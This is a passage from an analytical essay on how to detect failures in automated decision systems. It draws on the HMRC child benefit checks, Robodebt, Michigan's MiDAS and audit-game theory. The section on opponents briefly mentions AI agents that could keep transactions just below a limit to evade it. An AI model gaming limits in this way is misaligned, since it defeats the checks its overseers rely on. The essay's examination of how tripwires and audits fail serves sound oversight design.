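Stopping new enquiries did not by itself help people whose payments HMRC had already suspended. HMRC began running the simplified PAYE check on open cases, and by mid-November had automatically restored 5,327 payments. It also set up a team to take calls, accepted confirmation by phone and gave people four more weeks to reply. By the end of December it had completed 93% of the enquiries in which it confirmed the claimant as eligible, leaving about 1,000 eligible claimants with cases still open.

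### Why other figures gave no warning

Complaints did not rise, but HMRC counted them for child benefit as a whole. The suspended claimants were only 0.3% of the families who receive it, so even a large increase among them might not have been noticeable in the total. People whose money has stopped are also likely to phone before they complain formally. HMRC later cited the low number of complaints and the £3,200 of compensation it had paid to 51 people. Those 51 were about one in 280 of the eligible claimants, but only people who could show financial loss or distress qualified for compensation, so their number is also a poor measure of how many suffered.

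The Home Office matched about the same share of claimants as in the pilot, so HMRC did not notice the longer travel period at first. The auditors do not explain why the share stayed the same, although five years should contain more absences than one. Checking the date of the oldest journey in the file would have revealed the change on the first day. A one-year search would not have included the trip to Portugal that Sharna Vincent's family booked in October 2023 but cancelled because of a serious illness. HMRC's letter reached her two years later, according to The Detail's *Calls for inquiry as faulty Home Office data leaves thousands*. HMRC also opened enquiries about children who were born after the supposed absence, which comparing the two dates would have prevented.

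An internal HMRC document said the data exchange with the Home Office was working as expected, yet forecast that about 64% of the cases would prove ineligible, according to The Detail's *HMRC child benefit crackdown under investigation after thousands of families wrongly targeted*. The exchange may well have worked, but checking that files arrive in the right format cannot show whether the people listed in them have emigrated.

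The outcomes of the enquiries would have been a better signal, but they came late and were misleading at first. In a letter to the Treasury Committee, Marks (2026) reports that the ineligible share of all closed cases was 19% at the end of October, 8% in November and December, 27% in January and 41% in February, and had settled at 39% by July. Claimants who still live in the country tend to answer their letters, but many who have left do not, so HMRC decided most of the ineligible cases last. A tripwire set to trip below 50%, for example, would have tripped in October even if the process had been sound, so HMRC would have had to compare these cases with pilot cases of the same age.

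Marks allowed for this when he appeared before the Treasury Committee in January. By then HMRC had confirmed 71% of the claimants as eligible and only 5% as ineligible, but he correctly expected the ineligible share to end up between 30% and 50%. The 71% was also wrong. It represented 17,048 claimants at the end of December, but his later letter gives 12,800 for the same month. An automatic stop based on the earlier count would have used a figure about a third too high.

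The national total also hid a much higher error rate in Northern Ireland. Many residents fly out from a local airport and come home across the land border with Ireland, so the data showed them leaving but not returning. HMRC opened 826 enquiries there and confirmed that 744 of the claimants (90%) were eligible. Jonathan Athow, a senior HMRC official, told the Treasury Committee that the pilot had probably looked at only 140 cases in Northern Ireland, which may have been too few to reveal the problem.

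That seems doubtful. If 90% of those 140 claimants had been eligible, the pilot would have found 126 eligible claimants there instead of the 54 expected at its average rate, a difference of more than 12 standard deviations. Even 20 cases would have produced about 18 eligible claimants instead of eight. The PAYE check would have removed some eligible claimants beforehand, so the real gap was probably smaller, but more likely nobody separated the results by region. HMRC also had trouble with regional breakdowns later. The Detail reported that HMRC first gave a figure of 346 affected claimants in Northern Ireland, then corrected it to about 800.

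Some useful figures did not exist. HMRC could not tell the auditors the average time it took to restore a payment, or how many people had received the 73-question form. Its regular measures were the number of eligible and ineligible claimants it identified and the losses it prevented.

### Checking fifty claimants in August

HMRC did not have enough experienced staff to check everyone in PAYE, but a shadow audit needs very few staff. By 10 August, HMRC had opened enquiries into 650 claimants. If it had looked up a random 50 of them in PAYE, and if these early cases resembled the later ones, it would have found about 11 people with evidence of a job in the UK. The chance of finding fewer than three would have been less than one in 2,000, so a tripwire set at three would almost certainly have tripped. Stopping then would have prevented about 23,100 suspensions, roughly 13,700 of them of eligible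 claimants.

HMRC could also have finished the first batch before it opened more. Claimants had a month to reply, so most replies to the first two weeks' letters were due by about 10 September. In the following week HMRC raised the number of new enquiries from 268 to 1,438. According to Marks, HMRC began deciding eligibility only in October, although the weekly counts suggest that about 240 enquiries had closed by mid-September. If HMRC had waited for a proper set of results, it would have suspended about 2,000 claimants before it learned how many were eligible.

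Either approach would have required someone with the authority to hold back the rollout. An internal audit in December 2025 found that no single senior official was responsible for it and that staff had made the main decisions without enough scrutiny. The lack of experienced staff was a smaller obstacle than it had seemed in May. Within weeks of the problem becoming public, HMRC had trained the new staff to do the simplified PAYE check.

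### The restart

HMRC restarted enquiries in March 2026, with a limit of 50 new cases a week. A separate team checked the handling of every case, and staff phoned claimants to check whether they had understood the new letters. HMRC raised the limit to 100 in the second half of April. It had restored the PAYE check, added ferry and train journeys to the travel data, and excluded people in Northern Ireland who had travelled to Ireland.

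HMRC also now gives claimants at least a month to reply before it suspends payments. For an eligible family, this probably matters more than all the improvements in matching. A false match used to stop their payments for weeks, but now they have some paperwork to do and lose money only if they don't respond.

By 27 July HMRC had opened almost 4,100 new enquiries, according to Marks. At 50 and then 100 a week it would have opened about 1,800, so it must have raised the limit well beyond 100 by the summer. It has since ended the special precautions and runs the checks as normal business. Almost half of the 650 or so cases closed by then were ineligible, which Marks compares with 39% in the first rollout. But half of the first rollout's decided cases were also ineligible if we leave out the 5,327 claimants whom the PAYE check cleared. The restored PAYE check could therefore account for the whole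 improvement. The share may also change, because more than four in five of the new cases were still open. Neither Marks nor the auditors mention a figure at which HMRC would stop again.

Opinion in Parliament has been critical of the rollout but not of the idea. The Treasury Committee's chair, Meg Hillier, called HMRC "cavalier with people's finances" in the BBC's *HMRC's suspension of child benefit payments 'cavalier'*, but also thought it right to look for new ways to fight fraud. The National Audit Office reached a similar verdict. It found that HMRC had suspended more eligible claimants than it needed to, and that it should not let the experience deter it from trying new methods. (The National Audit Office's press release puts the number of eligible claimants affected at "over 8000", which apparently leaves out those whom the PAYE check cleared. With them, the total is more than 14,000.)

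Geoffrey Clifton-Brown, who chairs the Public Accounts Committee, praised the pilot as innovative but called the rollout "poorly managed", according to Civil Service World's *HMRC ‘must learn lessons’ from botched crackdown on Child Benefit fraud*. His committee has opened its own inquiry, *HMRC’s anti-fraud intervention on child benefit* (2026). The committee invited written evidence until 3 July 2026 and has not yet scheduled a hearing.

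HMRC estimates that the first rollout saved £60 million before costs, compared with the £128 million it had assumed for the year. That is roughly £6,300 for each of the 9,500 or so ineligible claims, or nearly three years of payments for a family with two children, so the estimate presumably includes money that HMRC would otherwise have paid in later years. HMRC had originally forecast savings of £366 million over five years and a return of £14 for every pound spent, while the government usually expects at least £3. Marks now expects the savings to fall short of the roughly £350 million in the 2024 budget. To make up some of the difference, HMRC proposes to search a longer period of travel, which it previously did unintentionally, and to exclude anyone whose absence came before their claim.

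## Which failures pass under every population check?

An operator that charts volume, cost and appeals and also audits random cases will eventually detect most faults, but each check misses some. The charts show no change when a fault leaves every total the same or has been present from the first day. A single irreversible decision does all its harm before any rate can change.

### Errors that cancel

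Suppose an update to the hypothetical insurer's system swaps two diagnosis codes. Each day the system now denies 100 valid claims it used to pay and pays 100 bad claims it used to deny. It still denies 2,000 claims and pays 18,000. If the swapped claims are about the same size, the total payout also stays at about $3.6 million. Every chart of volume, cost and outcomes stays flat while wrong decisions rise from 460 a day to 660.

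The appeal success rate might reveal the fault, but only weeks later and only if the wrongly denied patients appeal. It is better to audit denials and payments separately. The fault doubles the share of denials that are wrong, from 5% to 10%. If auditors check 100 random denials a day, a cumulative sum of their findings would detect that rise in about three days, with a false alarm about every two years. An audit of 300 payments a day would need about three weeks to detect the fault, because the share of payments that are wrong rises only from 2% to 2.6%. Whoever investigates the rise in wrong denials should therefore check payments too, even if the payment chart has not yet raised an alarm.

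An audit can also hide errors if it nets overpayments against underpayments. A $500 overpayment and a $500 underpayment would then cancel out, but they should count as $1,000 of error.

### Harm to a small group

Suppose the fault affects only the 1% of claimants who file in a foreign language, and the system denies 40% of their claims instead of 10%. They file 200 claims a day, so their daily denials rise from 20 to 80, and the insurer's total rises from 2,000 to 2,060. A three-sigma limit on the total takes 18 days on average to detect this rise. A separate chart for this group has a limit of about 33 denials, so it trips at midnight on the first day.

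But the insurer has to know which group to chart. If it records ten characteristics of each claimant, with four categories each, it has 40 groups to watch, plus 720 defined by two characteristics, such as older people in one region. With the usual limits, 760 charts produce about two false alarms a day. Faults in very small groups also take longer to detect: about a week for even a jump from 10% to 40% in a group that files two claims a day.

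Nobody can chart a characteristic that isn't in the records, so if the insurer doesn't record language, its best chance of catching this failure is the random audit of denials. Auditors who read 100 denials a day would find about 54 wrong ones in a week instead of the usual 35, and about 20 of the 54 would come from this 1% of claimants. They would probably notice the pattern if they wrote down the reason for each error, but might not if they only marked each denial "right" or "wrong".

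*Right-to-Override for Critical Urban Control Systems* (Mushkani, 2025) shows that a total can miss large differences between groups. Mushkani simulated a day of electricity shortage with two groups of customers, one of which had medical or accessibility needs. Two control policies each cut 76.51 megawatt-hours, but the first took 49.72 of these from the vulnerable group and the second took 14.22. Relative to each group's demand, the vulnerable customers lost 5.61 times as much as the others under the first policy and 0.69 times as much under the second. Mushkani deliberately held the total constant, used artificial data and designed the first policy to disadvantage the vulnerable group, so the simulation can't show how common such harm is.

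His remedy is a tripwire on the ratio between the groups. He suggests 1.2 as an illustrative threshold, above which a city official could pause the system for up to 72 hours. Unlike a chart for one group, a ratio cancels out anything that affects both groups equally, such as cold weather, and it works from the first day because it needs no history.

Data on groups can also be too thin to settle whether a system is biased, as Essex Police in England found with live facial recognition. The force's cameras compare passers-by with a watchlist. Officers handle the individual alerts, but measuring bias across groups poses the same problem. The force last used the system on 26 August 2025 and then paused it over possible bias, according to Computer Weekly's *Essex Police halts live facial recognition over bias and accuracy risks*. It had commissioned two tests, both published in March 2026. A Cambridge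 University study found that the system was significantly more likely to identify black participants correctly than others. The National Physical Laboratory also found that the system matched black men most reliably and white men least, but the difference was not statistically significant.

Both studies found a difference in the same direction and differ only on whether chance could explain it, but the force summarised them as one study that indicated potential bias and one that did not. Small tests often miss real differences. If a system recognises 90% of one group and 80% of another, a test with 50 volunteers from each group would find a significant difference less than a third of the time, while a test with 200 from each would find one about four times in five.

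Essex Police has since revised its policies and says it is confident it can resume. It would be in a stronger position if it first decided how large a difference it would tolerate, then tested enough people to detect one of that size.

### A baseline that moves with the fault

Suppose the insurer compares each day's denials with the average for the same weekday over the previous eight weeks, and a fault raises the number of wrongful denials per day by five every week. The average lags 4.5 weeks behind, so the daily count is always about 22 denials, or half a standard deviation, above it. After a year, the system wrongly denies 260 more claims a day than it did before the fault, and it has wrongly denied about 48,000 more in total. The chart might trip a few times during the year, but staff who investigate will find nothing that changed that week.

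A cumulative sum that compares each day's denials with the original 2,000 would trip after six or seven weeks, when the fault has caused fewer than 1,000 extra wrongful denials. A fixed baseline also trips when the business changes for good reasons, and someone will then want to update it. The insurer should allow the update only after a random audit shows that the error rate hasn't risen. It needs the same rule for thresholds, because staff who raise a threshold slightly after every apparent false alarm will end up raising it along with the fault.

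### A checker that makes the same mistake

An operator may use a second model to check the first. Suppose the second model flags 80% of the insurer's 360 wrong payments a day, so 72 go through. But if both models were trained on old records in which staff routinely approved one kind of invalid bill, both will approve it. If half of the wrong payments are of this kind, the second model misses all 180 of them and 36 of the others, so 216 go through. The models now disagree less often, which a manager could easily mistake for an improvement.

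The insurer can test for this by having experts read a random sample of the payments that both models approved. About 1.2% of those are wrong, so a sample of 300 has a 97% chance of containing at least one. Checking against a different source of information also helps. In the British child benefit case, payroll records exposed mistakes that no check of the travel data alone would have found.

People can also make the same mistake as a system. Australian job seekers who repeatedly miss appointments or fail to meet other obligations can lose their income support. Until 2022, the law required officials to reduce or cancel the payments of anyone who persistently did so without a reasonable excuse. An amendment that year gave officials discretion, so they had to consider each person's circumstances first. The agencies responsible did not update their computer system, which kept cancelling payments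 automatically.

The system unlawfully cancelled the payments of 964 people, little more than one a day, before the employment department paused these cancellations in July 2024, according to *Automation in the Targeted Compliance Framework* (2025). The report is by the Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates how government agencies treat the public. Since the system behaved exactly as it had before the amendment, a chart of its decisions would have shown no change.

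The agencies' quality assurance also missed the fault. Checking that a system follows its instructions can't show that the instructions are out of date. The pause was also too narrow, because another 45 people lost their payments under a different section of the law before the department paused those cancellations. An operator can reduce this risk by listing the legal provision behind each automated rule and having a lawyer check the rule whenever that provision changes.

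### Robodebt

Australia's Robodebt scheme was wrong from the start, so it never had a healthy baseline. The Department of Human Services (DHS) ran it from 2015 to 2019 to recover welfare payments from people who had supposedly under-reported their earnings. A royal commission, a public inquiry with strong legal powers, investigated the scheme, and Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023) reprints the commission's overview.

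Robodebt's central mistake was to divide a person's annual income evenly across fortnights. Entitlement depended on what the person earned in each fortnight, but the tax office often had only a total for the year. Suppose someone earned A$26,000 in the first half of a year, lost their job and correctly reported no income while on benefits in the second half. Averaging gives A$1,000 for each of the 26 fortnights, so this person appears to have hidden A$1,000 in every fortnight on benefits. The system prompted people to explain such differences online. If they didn't reply, or couldn't find payslips that might be five years old, it raised a debt. By 27 January 2017 it had raised debts based on averaged income against 99,404 people, 76% of those it had processed.

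There was no shortage of warnings:

| Date | Warning | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Late 2014 | Lawyers at the Department of Social Services, which was responsible for the policy, advised that averaging might be inconsistent with the law | The proposal that went to Cabinet did not mention averaging |
| 2015 | Only about 40% of people contacted in pilots got in touch, so most could expect an averaged debt | DHS launched the online system without properly evaluating the pilots |
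| December 2016 and January 2017 | News reports described demonstrably wrong debts, and the national welfare council wrote to the minister | Ministers defended the scheme, and DHS paused it for improvements but kept averaging |
| From 2016 | A tribunal rejected averaged debts in 431 cases | DHS corrected those cases and kept averaging |
| August 2018 | Outside solicitors advised in a draft that averaging was not permissible | Nobody had the advice finalised or acted on it |
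| September 2019 | The Solicitor-General, a senior government lawyer, gave similar advice | The government stopped raising debts from averaging alone in November |

The tribunal cases show how easily a total can hide a clear signal. The tribunal accepted averaging in 114 cases, according to The Canberra Times' *Like reading your own obituary*, so it rejected the method in 79% of the cases that depended on it. The commissioner found that the 114 decisions had not considered the relevant law. But in the 11 months to May 2024, the tribunal finalised 10,682 cases involving DHS's successor, according to the Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Learning from merits review* (2024). If it was about as busy in the Robodebt years, the 431 cases were about 1% of this work and would hardly have changed the overall rate at which it overturned decisions. To see the pattern, someone had to sort the rulings by reason.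 Elizabeth Bundy, who ran the department's internal reviews, told the royal commission that she had never read a 2017 ruling that the debts were not legally enforceable, according to The New Daily's *Official never read key robodebt ruling* (2023).

DHS had also weakened the signals that might have reached it from the public. It deliberately left the responsible division's phone number off its letters to make people respond online. In the British child benefit case, a rise in phone calls alerted the tax authority. Robodebt's debt notices also didn't explain the calculation, so few people could have known what to appeal against.

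The Ombudsman's 2017 investigation should have been an independent check, but it relied on explanations from the departments under investigation. Its report that April concluded that the system's rules reflected the law, and DHS resumed the scheme. The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026) found that one senior official, Serena Wilson, had intentionally misled the Ombudsman during the 2017 investigation. Another, Mark Withnell, had intentionally misled the social services department in 2015 while officials were preparing the proposal for Cabinet. The commission found no corrupt conduct by the other four people it investigated.

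About four in five of the scheme's reviews came after the warnings of early 2017. A footnote in the Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet's *Government Response* (2023) gives 220,439 reviews before 2017 and 928,751 in the programmes that followed. The government refunded A$746 million to about 381,000 people and wrote off A$1.751 billion in debts.

DHS could have tested averaging before the launch. Its officers had been checking about 20,000 mismatched files a year by hand, asking employers for details where necessary. Running the new calculation on 100 of those files and comparing the results with the officers' findings would have shown how often averaging produced a false debt. But by early 2017 the department had ample evidence of the problem, so another alarm would probably have changed little unless somebody outside the department could act on it.

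Later reforms deal mainly with how agencies respond to such evidence. The Commonwealth Ombudsman's 2024 report recommends that agencies report quarterly to senior executives on the themes of tribunal decisions and the share of decisions overturned. In its *Statement of Commitment learning from merits review*, Services Australia, which replaced DHS, promises a legal review of every decision the tribunal changes. If DHS had done this for Robodebt, its lawyers would have seen the same objection hundreds of times.

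### Michigan's fraud findings

Michigan made a similar mistake in unemployment benefits. Between October 2013 and August 2015, the state used its computer system MiDAS to accuse people of fraud, often without any human involvement. It later reviewed 62,784 fraud findings that nobody had appealed. It reversed 85% of the 40,195 findings made by computer alone and 44% of the 22,589 that an investigator had also handled, according to the Michigan Talent Investment Agency's *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017). In total, it reversed about 44,000 findings, or 70%. The difference suggests that investigators prevented some mistakes, but the cases that reached them may also have been stronger to begin with.

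Earlier figures differ because they cover only part of the cases. Michigan Public's *State review* (2016) reported that 93% of the findings checked in a first partial review were wrong. By May 2017 the state had reviewed 14,454 of another 28,000 cases and reversed 47.5%. In 72% of those reversals, it had averaged a worker's wages over a whole quarter, according to the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017). Someone who worked in January and claimed benefits in March would therefore have seemed to be working while claiming.

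The overall reversal rate would have been badly misleading. People appealed only 4,955 cases, about 7% of the total, so even if they had won every appeal, the state would have reversed only 7% of its fraud findings. It later reversed ten times that share of the cases nobody appealed. The appeal success rate was much closer to the truth. A state audit in February 2016 found that only 8% of appeals ended with the fraud finding upheld, according to Open Minds' *Michigan's Automated Unemployment Claims System Wrongly Accused At Least 20,000 Of Fraud* (2017). The state had already ended automatic fraud findings by then. FOX 17's *New state audit highlights state unemployment agency's alleged shortcomings* (2016) reported that another audit found the agency needed to explain its accusations better. Poor explanations may be one reason so few people appealed.

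A very small shadow audit would have been enough if the auditor had used the right definition of an error. With 85% of the computer's findings wrong, an expert who read ten at random would almost certainly have found at least five errors. In most of the reversed cases, people had received money they weren't entitled to but hadn't meant to deceive anyone. An auditor who checked only for overpayments would have called these cases correct, even though an honest person had been accused of fraud. An auditor who accepted averaged wages as evidence would have missed many of the other errors.

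### A single irreversible decision

The royal commission identified at least three suicides that appeared to result from Robodebt's debt notices, and the commissioner was confident there had been other such tragedies, according to The Daily Aus' *Crude and cruel*. Refunds came too late for these people. Three deaths over several years among hundreds of thousands of people would not have stood out in any death rate.

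Population checks need several events before they can detect a change. If the insurer's system refuses an urgent operation and the patient dies, that refusal raises the day's share of denials by only 0.005 percentage points. Even a breaker set to trip at the first irreversible harm would trip only after the patient had died.

The best remedy is to identify such decisions in advance and keep the system from completing them alone. If 20 of the insurer's 2,000 daily denials concern urgent treatment, one doctor can review them in under seven hours. Sometimes a delay is enough. If a platform hides a suspended user's photos for a month before deleting them, it can still restore them if the suspension was a mistake. But the system has to recognise which cases are urgent, and an urgent claim with the wrong code may look routine.

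### Opponents who know the limits

Like the AI agents that could stay just below a transaction limit, anyone submitting false claims has a reason to split a large sum into smaller ones. Adding up payments by owner helps only if the insurer knows the real owner. Keeping the limit secret helps for a while, but employees know it and outsiders can often guess it from what gets through.

Random inspection doesn't depend on secrecy in the same way. *Audit Games* (2013) models a contest between a defender, such as a hospital, and an employee who might snoop in patients' records. The defender chooses how likely it is to inspect each record and how severely to punish violations. The employee knows both before deciding whether to snoop and in which record. In this model the defender does better by committing to a policy first than in any equilibrium where neither side commits. The defender can therefore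 publish how often it inspects, as long as nobody can predict which records it will choose.

A simplified version shows how much inspection is necessary. Suppose an opponent gains g from a false claim that nobody inspects and pays a penalty f if caught. If inspection always detects a false claim, cheating stops paying when:

chance of inspection ≥ g ÷ (g + f)

For a $200 claim and a penalty of $1,800, the insurer has to inspect 10% of claims. With 18,000 payments a day, that takes about 75 reviewers. If it inspects only 1%, the penalty has to be $19,800. Larger claims need more inspection. At the same $1,800 penalty, the insurer would have to inspect about 92% of $20,000 claims. If reviewers recognise only half of the false claims they read, it has to inspect twice as many $200 claims.

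Raising the penalty is cheaper than hiring reviewers, but it harms each falsely accused person more. FOX 17 reported that Michigan had fined innocent people tens of thousands of dollars.

The number of qualified auditors is another constraint. In *Audit Games with Multiple Defender Resources* (2014), each auditor can inspect only certain targets. Suppose only two of the insurer's reviewers can judge claims for medical equipment. Together they can read 48 of the 1,000 such claims a day, or about 5%, and hiring more people to read dental claims won't raise that share.

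The order in which auditors review alerts also matters. If they always start with the most serious type and run out of time before the least serious, an opponent can rely on the least serious alerts going unread. *Get Your Workload in Order* (2018) therefore proposes a random order, with a threshold for each type of alert. Its model simplifies real life by assuming that each opponent attacks at most one victim. *Optimally Auditing Adversarial Agents* (2026) considers many opponents with different incentives at once, and notes that calculating the best policy in games of this general kind is hard even with two opponents.

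All this theory depends on the penalty reaching the offender. A penalty doesn't deter someone who uses a stolen identity and disappears, as the organisation behind the alleged catheter fraud is accused of doing on a large scale. Against such people, inspecting 10% of claims stops only about 10% of the false ones, so the insurer has to rely on billing charts and on holding suspicious payments.

### Operators who change the figures

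The people who run a system can also keep a tripwire from tripping. In the earlier example, a fault raised the insurer's denials to 2,480 a day, or 12.4%, just above its 12% tripwire. If a manager reclassifies 100 of those denials as "returned for more information", the share drops to 11.9% and the system keeps running, though the patients are no better off. The manager may even believe the new label is more accurate.

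An operator that settles every case it expects to lose can also truthfully report that no court has ruled against it. In 2019, a Robodebt recipient challenged her debt in the Federal Court. DHS could have defended averaging and obtained a ruling, but it recalculated her debt to zero in the hope of ending the case. The Ombudsman's proposed quarterly reports therefore include settlements as well as tribunal decisions.

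Requiring the outcomes to add up is a good defence against relabelling. The insurer received 20,000 claims, so the claims it paid, denied, returned and left waiting must total 20,000. If it normally returns 50 claims a day, the extra 100 would triple that figure and set off the alarm on a chart of returned claims. When someone changes a definition, the insurer should calculate the figure under both the old and new definitions for a few months. Auditors should draw their sample from the list of incoming claims, because a list of denials prepared by the manager would leave out the relabelled ones.

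These rules work only if the manager can't also change them. The Board of Veterans' Appeals set its own definition of an error and reported 94% accuracy. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) recommended that Australia consider giving an independent body the power to monitor and audit automated decisions, including their fairness. It also recommended making the rules and algorithms available to outside experts. The government accepted all the numbered recommendations, at least in principle. An outside body would still need its own access to the original cases, because officials misled the Ombudsman in 2017 even though it was independent.

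## Can population checks replace a look at the individual case?

Suppose the hypothetical insurer has outside auditors who draw the samples themselves, and nobody can relabel a denial. Of the system's 2,000 denials a day, the usual 100 are still wrong. A patient who receives one of those 100 can object that nobody considered her claim. One view is that the insurer owes her that consideration however accurate its system is on average. The other is that its reviewers would protect more patients by sampling denials and fixing the common causes of error than by glancing at every file.

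American judges and legal scholars have argued about this for decades in cases about public benefits. The US Constitution guarantees "due process", which means a fair procedure before the government takes away someone's liberty or property. This guarantee doesn't bind private insurers, but the arguments on both sides apply to them too.

### Mathews v. Eldridge

In 1970 the U.S. Supreme Court ruled in *Goldberg v. Kelly* that a welfare agency had to hold a hearing, much like a trial, before it stopped someone's payments. Six years later, in *Mathews v. Eldridge*, the Court refused to extend that right to disability insurance. Eldridge had answered a questionnaire about his condition. The agency then told him it planned to end his benefits, and he wrote back that he was still disabled, but it ended them anyway. He could have asked for a hearing afterwards and received back pay if he won, but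 that process took more than a year.

The Court weighed three things: what the person stands to lose, how likely the existing procedure is to go wrong and how much another safeguard would help, and what that safeguard would cost the government. It gave no formula, but an operator can make a rough calculation from the same factors. The insurer would need about 83 reviewers to read all 2,000 denials at 20 minutes each. If each reviewer costs $480 a day and together they find 80 of the 100 wrong denials, the insurer spends about $40,000 a day, or $500 for each wrong denial it prevents. That is too much to spend if the patient would lose $200, but well worth it if she would lose an operation.

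The Court judged the risk of error by "the generality of cases, not the rare exceptions", but it used that average only to choose a procedure, which every claimant then received. Before it stopped the payments, the agency summarised its evidence for each claimant, opened the file to their representative and considered a written reply. The Court described the essence of due process as "notice of the case against him and opportunity to meet it". An insurer that sent out denials without reasons would fail that test even if its audits were perfect.

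The Court also distrusted the statistics. The two sides claimed reversal rates from 3.3% to 58.6%. The 58.6% figure was the share of appealed decisions that were reversed after a hearing. Reversals came to 12.2% of all denials, or 3.3% without the reversals that the agency had made itself at the first, faster stage of review. None of these was an error rate, because claimants could add evidence at any time, and the agency ordered new medical examinations in 30% to 40% of appealed cases. The Court called the figures relevant but "not controlling".

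The majority's own use of averages also had a weakness, since its conclusion may have been wrong for the Eldridges even if it was right for the typical family. The majority reasoned that disability benefits, unlike welfare, don't depend on poverty, so most people could wait for a hearing. Disabled workers' families had an average of $4,862 in cash and investments in 1965, but the median was only $940. Justice Brennan pointed out in dissent that the Eldridges had lost their home and furniture and that the whole family was sleeping in one bed.

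### What a patient gets from being heard

A hearing can matter even when it doesn't make decisions more accurate. *Due Process and the Right to an Individualized Hearing* describes it as a source of power, because people learn why the government is acting against them and can oppose it, sometimes changing its aims. People who received Robodebt's unexplained debt notices had little of this power.

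Crootof, Kaminski and Price (2023), in *Humans in the Loop*, list nine reasons why lawmakers put a person into an automated decision. One is dignity, an argument they divide into a strong and a weak version. In the strong version, a human decision-maker shows respect simply by being human. Cigna's batch signatures are a hard case for this version, since a human doctor signed every refusal and the patients gained nothing. Its defenders could fairly reply that the doctors never considered the claims, but they would then be conceding that the consideration matters rather than the human presence.

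This brings it close to the weak version, in which people are valuable for what they can do, such as listen to an objection or take account of unusual circumstances. Crootof and colleagues give the example of software that estimates a treatment's risk by assuming the patient can have a blood transfusion. The estimate may be excellent on average but badly wrong for a Jehovah's Witness who refuses blood. No monitoring chart would reveal the problem, and a random audit would probably miss it because such patients are rare. A doctor would quickly find out by talking to the patient.

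Population checks can take over some of the nine roles. Audits can find errors, a circuit breaker can stop a failing system, and a rate limit can slow one down as well as a human approver can. They can't explain a decision to the person affected or hear a reply. Crootof and colleagues suggest much the same division, with audits and performance measures for correcting errors and a right to contest decisions for protecting dignity. (Some of the other roles have little to do with either, such as preserving jobs or taking the blame when something goes wrong.)

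A right to contest leaves the work to the person already harmed, and most people don't use it, as the appeal figures show. The insurer can make contesting easier by stating the specific reason for each denial and accepting objections by phone, but some patients will be too ill to call, and only a review that starts without their request can help them.

### Is a look at every case worth much?

The case for sampling depends on the claim that people who check an automated system one decision at a time catch few of its mistakes. Green (2021), in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, examined 41 laws, guidelines and manuals that call for such checks. Twenty restrict decisions made "solely" by automated means, 14 stress human discretion, and seven call for "meaningful" human involvement, though none of the seven defines "meaningful" precisely.

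Green concludes that most of the research contradicts the assumption behind all three groups. Automation bias is one reason, but people who disagree with an algorithm also often make the decision worse. London police judged a facial recognition system's matches to be correct at three times the actual rate. When American judges departed from the scores that predict whether a defendant will reoffend or miss a court date, they frequently did so to detain people whom the tool recommended releasing. They were also often harsher on Black defendants than on white defendants with the same score.

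Green adds that a duty of human oversight can protect the people who chose the system. After a faulty facial recognition match led Detroit police to arrest the wrong man, the police chief blamed a "horrible investigation", although he had admitted that the system was wrong 96% of the time. Green holds the police chief and the system's suppliers more responsible than the officers.

This evidence is strong against nominal or hurried review but weaker against careful review. Most of it concerns people who see a recommendation first and then decide whether to follow it. Green himself mentions that child-welfare staff in Pennsylvania overrode many errors made by their screening tool, and that people do better if they form a preliminary judgment before seeing the algorithm's. In Michigan, the error rate was much lower when investigators were involved.

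The choice also depends on the number of reviewers. Suppose the insurer has ten. If they read all 2,000 denials, they have 2.4 minutes for each. If they take the full 20 minutes, they can read 240 and will find about 12 of the 100 wrong denials, assuming they recognise every error. The hurried reading therefore corrects more cases if it catches more than 12% of the errors. That rate is not hard to reach, since an obvious mistake such as a missing field takes seconds to spot.

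The main advantage of careful reading is that it can reveal causes. If a misread diagnosis code produces 60 of the 100 wrong denials, about seven of the 12 that the reviewers find each day will have that cause. Once someone fixes the misreading, all 60 stop. Hurried reviewers might also notice the pattern, but only if they had time to work out and record why each denial was wrong.

Individual appeals are poor at correcting systematic errors. At a symposium held by ACUS (2020), a US agency that advises on government procedure, a speaker recalled that the legal scholar Jerry Mashaw had found them extremely ineffective for this purpose. Mashaw had studied benefit decisions in the 1970s and found that the outcome depended more on who decided than on the facts. The tribunal rulings against Robodebt were also poor at correcting its systematic error.

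Citron (2008) argues in *Technological Due Process* that automated systems combine two kinds of decision that American law traditionally separates. Decisions about a person call for notice and a hearing, while general rules call for public consultation. A programmer who sets a condition for denying claims has in effect made a rule for everyone, and discussing that rule in 1,000 separate hearings would be slow.

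### When the quality managers fail

Sampling also relies on an untested assumption that an operator will fix the problems its audits find. *Due Process and Mass Adjudication* (Ames, Handan-Nader and colleagues, 2020) describes repeated false starts in quality programmes at three federal agencies as managers tried to balance speed against quality. Ho and colleagues found that random review at the Board of Veterans' Appeals made no appreciable difference to appeals. Ames and colleagues conclude that the Board used the review to give Congress an appearance of accuracy.

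They recommend combining outside intervention, oversight by the people affected and better internal management, rather than returning to individual hearings alone. Court-style rights have spread through American agencies since *Goldberg*, yet large agencies still struggle to decide accurately. In the forthcoming article *The New Due Process*, Engstrom, Marcus and Setzer (2027) apply a similar idea to civil courts, where many people have no lawyer. They want due process to cover how a court ensures accuracy across all its cases, as well as each person's chance to speak.

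Green would intervene earlier. He wants agencies to justify an algorithm publicly before they adopt it, test whether staff can oversee it effectively, and get democratic approval. He would leave a decision mainly to an algorithm only if the algorithm is reliable and the decision needs little discretion. People should decide alone when the algorithm is unreliable and the decision needs a lot of discretion. These requirements would probably have stopped Robodebt. They would do less about a fault that appears after approval, although Green also wants agencies to keep monitoring how staff use the system.

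### What the law requires

Lawmakers have given individual review and population checks different roles for different decisions. In the table, "alone" means that neither a person nor software checks the individual case.

| Rule | Duties for the whole stream | Duties for the single case | Is a population check alone enough? |
|---|---|---|---|
| US Rule 15c3-5, share trading | Limits on the total exposure of the broker and each customer | Automatic checks of each order's price and size, and for duplicates | No, but no person has to look |
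| EU Delegated Regulation 2017/589, algorithmic trading | Live monitoring and a way to cancel all open orders | Automatic checks of each order | No, but no person has to look |
| GDPR, Article 22 | None in this article | Usually a right to human intervention and to contest the decision | No |
| UK Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 | None in the articles on automated decisions | Information, a chance to respond, human intervention and a right to contest | No |
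| EU AI Act, Articles 14, 26 and 72 | Monitoring, and suspension if the system poses a risk | Human overseers who can disregard or reverse an output | No, but nobody has to read every case |
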